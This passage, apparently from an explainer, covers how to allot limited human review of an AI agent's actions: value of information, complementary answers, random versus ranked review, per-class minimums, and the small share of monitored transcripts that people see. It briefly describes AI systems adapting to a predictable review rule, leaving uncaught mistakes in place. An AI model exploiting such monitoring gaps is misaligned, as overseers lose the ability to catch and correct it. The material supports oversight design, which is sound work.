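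Reusing reviewers' answers matters much less in monitoring, where most of an approval's value usually comes from deciding whether the current action goes ahead. Reviewers can also make their answers more reusable by recording a reason. For example, "The user meant only the local copies" will help with more later decisions than "refused". By Blackwell's theorem, a record of both the answer and the reason is at least as valuable for every decision as a record of the answer alone.

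### Values that are hard to compute

A computer can calculate the value of a review almost instantly when the review settles one action, but the calculation is harder when several answers bear on the same decision.

Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied how hard it can be to calculate the value of information. One model they considered is *Naive Bayes*, in which a hidden fact, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous, produces several clues that are independent of each other once the fact is known. Finding the value of n yes-or-no clues may require considering 2ⁿ combinations of answers, which is about a thousand for ten clues and more than a billion billion for sixty.

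There is almost certainly no fast, general way to calculate the value of information. Krause and Guestrin show how to turn a logical formula into a Naive Bayes model in which the value of the clues equals the number of ways to make the formula true. A fast way to calculate the value would therefore also count those solutions quickly. This makes the calculation *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class of counting problems. Even an approximation within some fixed factor would show whether the formula has a solution, so no fast method can guarantee such an approximation unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Choosing the best set of clues is harder still in a somewhat broader family of models.

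These results concern the worst case and *relative* error. A company that only needs the value to within a few dollars can simulate possible answers and average the results. Krause and Guestrin suggest this kind of sampling for one of their methods. They also give a fast, exact method for chains, such as hourly readings from a sensor, in which each fact depends directly only on the one before it. They applied an approximate extension of this method to three light sensors in a building and found that one reading per sensor each day gave almost as much benefit as ten.

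A more practical problem is that two answers can be useful only in combination. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice, and the payment is safe only if the account number on the invoice matches the one in the supplier's contract. Knowing just one of the numbers doesn't help the agent tell whether they match. A rule that scores each question separately gives both a value of zero, so an agent following it never asks either. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calls such answers *informational complements*.

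Noisy answers can be complements too. In an example from Krause and Guestrin, a correct label gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and leaving the item unlabelled scores 0. The two possible labels are equally likely, and two independent tests are each right 75% of the time. Acting on one test has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as leaving the item unlabelled, so one test alone has no value. With both tests, one can label the item when they agree and leave it unlabelled when they don't. Both are right 9/16 of the time and both are wrong 1/16 of the time, so the expected score is 9/16 × 1 − 1/16 × 3 = 3/8.

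It is unclear how common such pairs are. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes the same kind of pair as the invoice example but finds none in the tasks it examines, in which people and AI make decisions together. When people can see the connection in advance, they can combine the pair into one question, such as "Do the account numbers match?"

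Information gain has an advantage over the value of information when questions are selected greedily, by adding the most helpful one each time. If the possible answers are independent once the facts of interest are known, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible information gain. Krause and Guestrin's *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2005) proves that no fast method can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP. The value of information has no such guarantee in general, because answers can be complements, worth more together than separately. But the guarantee for information gain covers only the amount of information, so a set of questions could achieve 63% of the possible gain, or even all of it, without changing any decision. And when each answer adds less value as others come in, greedy selection works well for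 the value of information too. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) studies this case and gives methods for choosing among such answers.

### Systems that respond to the selection rule

The calculations so far treat the AI system's behaviour as fixed. If it comes to depend on which cases people review, past failure rates are a poor guide to the cases they don't review. This can happen without any intention on the system's part, because training that penalises only the mistakes people catch can leave the other mistakes in place or make them more common.

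Any predictable rule has this weakness, whether it ranks by value of information or by entropy. The usual reply is to select some actions at random, so that every action has at least a small chance of review. If each action independently has a 2% chance of review, the chance that a hundred harmful actions all go unreviewed is only 13%. A single harmful action still has a 98% chance of going unreviewed, so random review discourages repeated misbehaviour much better than it prevents one disaster.

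### Dividing the budget

Confident errors and adaptation are both reasons to choose some reviews without using the model's estimates. Suppose a company has 100 reviews a day and gives 80 to the cases with the highest estimated value and 20 to cases chosen at random. The misjudged settings-file edits make up 5% of the agent's actions, so the random reviews include one a day on average. Since 1% of these edits are harmful, the reviewer will find the first harmful one after about 100 days on average, or later if the reviewer sometimes misses one.

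That is slow, but it may still pay. If the 20 reviews that the company gives up would have been worth $15 each, this costs at most $300 a day, or $30,000 over 100 days. A harmful edit is a hundred times as likely if the true rate is 1% as it is if the rate is 0.01%, so finding one is a good reason to check many more. Once the company has corrected its estimate, it can move the other 80 reviews to the settings file, where each is worth $99. If those reviews were worth an average of $40 before the move, this gains $4,720 a day and recovers the $30,000 in about a week. The random reviews are best seen as insurance against bad estimates, since the gain would be much smaller if the estimates had been good to begin with.

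Guaranteeing a minimum amount of human review for each class of action can help find the problem sooner. The table gives the average number of days to find a failure when 1% of the actions in a class are harmful and the reviewer recognizes every harmful action they review.

| Use of the 20 reviews | Class with 5% of actions | Class with 0.5% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 days | 1,000 days |
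| Equal minimum for 4 classes | 20 days | 20 days |
| Equal minimum for 10 classes | 50 days | 50 days |
| Equal minimum for 40 classes | 200 days | 200 days |

The minimum helps most with small classes. With 40 classes, the minimum is slower than random choice for a class with 5% of the actions, because that class gets only 2.5% of the reviews. The company also has to define the classes in advance, and a misjudged group may be hidden inside a larger class. A few random reviews protect against that.

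*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for checking whether people at AI companies understand the work AI does for them. Some audits would be random or spread across the organisation's units, and auditors could choose others by signs of risk. If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance drops to 16%, which is why the paper describes signs of risk as important when failures are rare.

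The division can also change as results come in. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Chowdhury, 2026) used Thompson sampling to decide which tests of an airline customer-service agent to repeat. The rule combined the failures seen so far with a score for how much damage each kind of failure could do, while exploring tests whose failure rates were uncertain. In a replay of 824 recorded trials, it reduced the share of the test budget used on scenarios that never failed from 34% to 2.8%. The advantage was largest when the budget was small. But the replay covered only 70 scenarios, and a live system has far more kinds of action.

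The scale of deployment limits what any mixture of ranked and random reviews can achieve. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those. Monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see roughly one in a million or fewer. If ten of the 50 weekly reviews went to random transcripts, even a year of them would probably miss a failure that occurs once in several thousand transcripts. At this scale, people would do better to use the random reviews on classes with severe possible losses, or on a random sample of the monitors' verdicts.

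### When to reduce total uncertainty instead

Total uncertainty is the better target when people are collecting labels that will serve many decisions nobody can yet list, such as labels for a reward model meant for several products or for a public dataset. Even then, it makes sense to count only uncertainty that labels can reduce in predictions someone is likely to need, as EPIG does.

Total uncertainty is also the better target when the final product is a forecast. A company that publishes probabilities for customers to use in their own decisions can't know their loss functions, so a general score such as the log or Brier score is a sensible substitute.

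Total uncertainty is sometimes easier to use, as when it ranks cases in the same order as value of information. At the very start of labelling, the probabilities both rules rely on are poor, and people may learn more from random or deliberately varied examples.

None of these reasons applies very well to approving an agent's commands. The company usually knows what will happen if nobody reviews a command, and it can at least tell that deleting a database is worse than misnaming a file. So a rough estimate of losses will usually direct reviewers better than entropy, provided that some reviews still go to commands the model rates as almost certainly safe.
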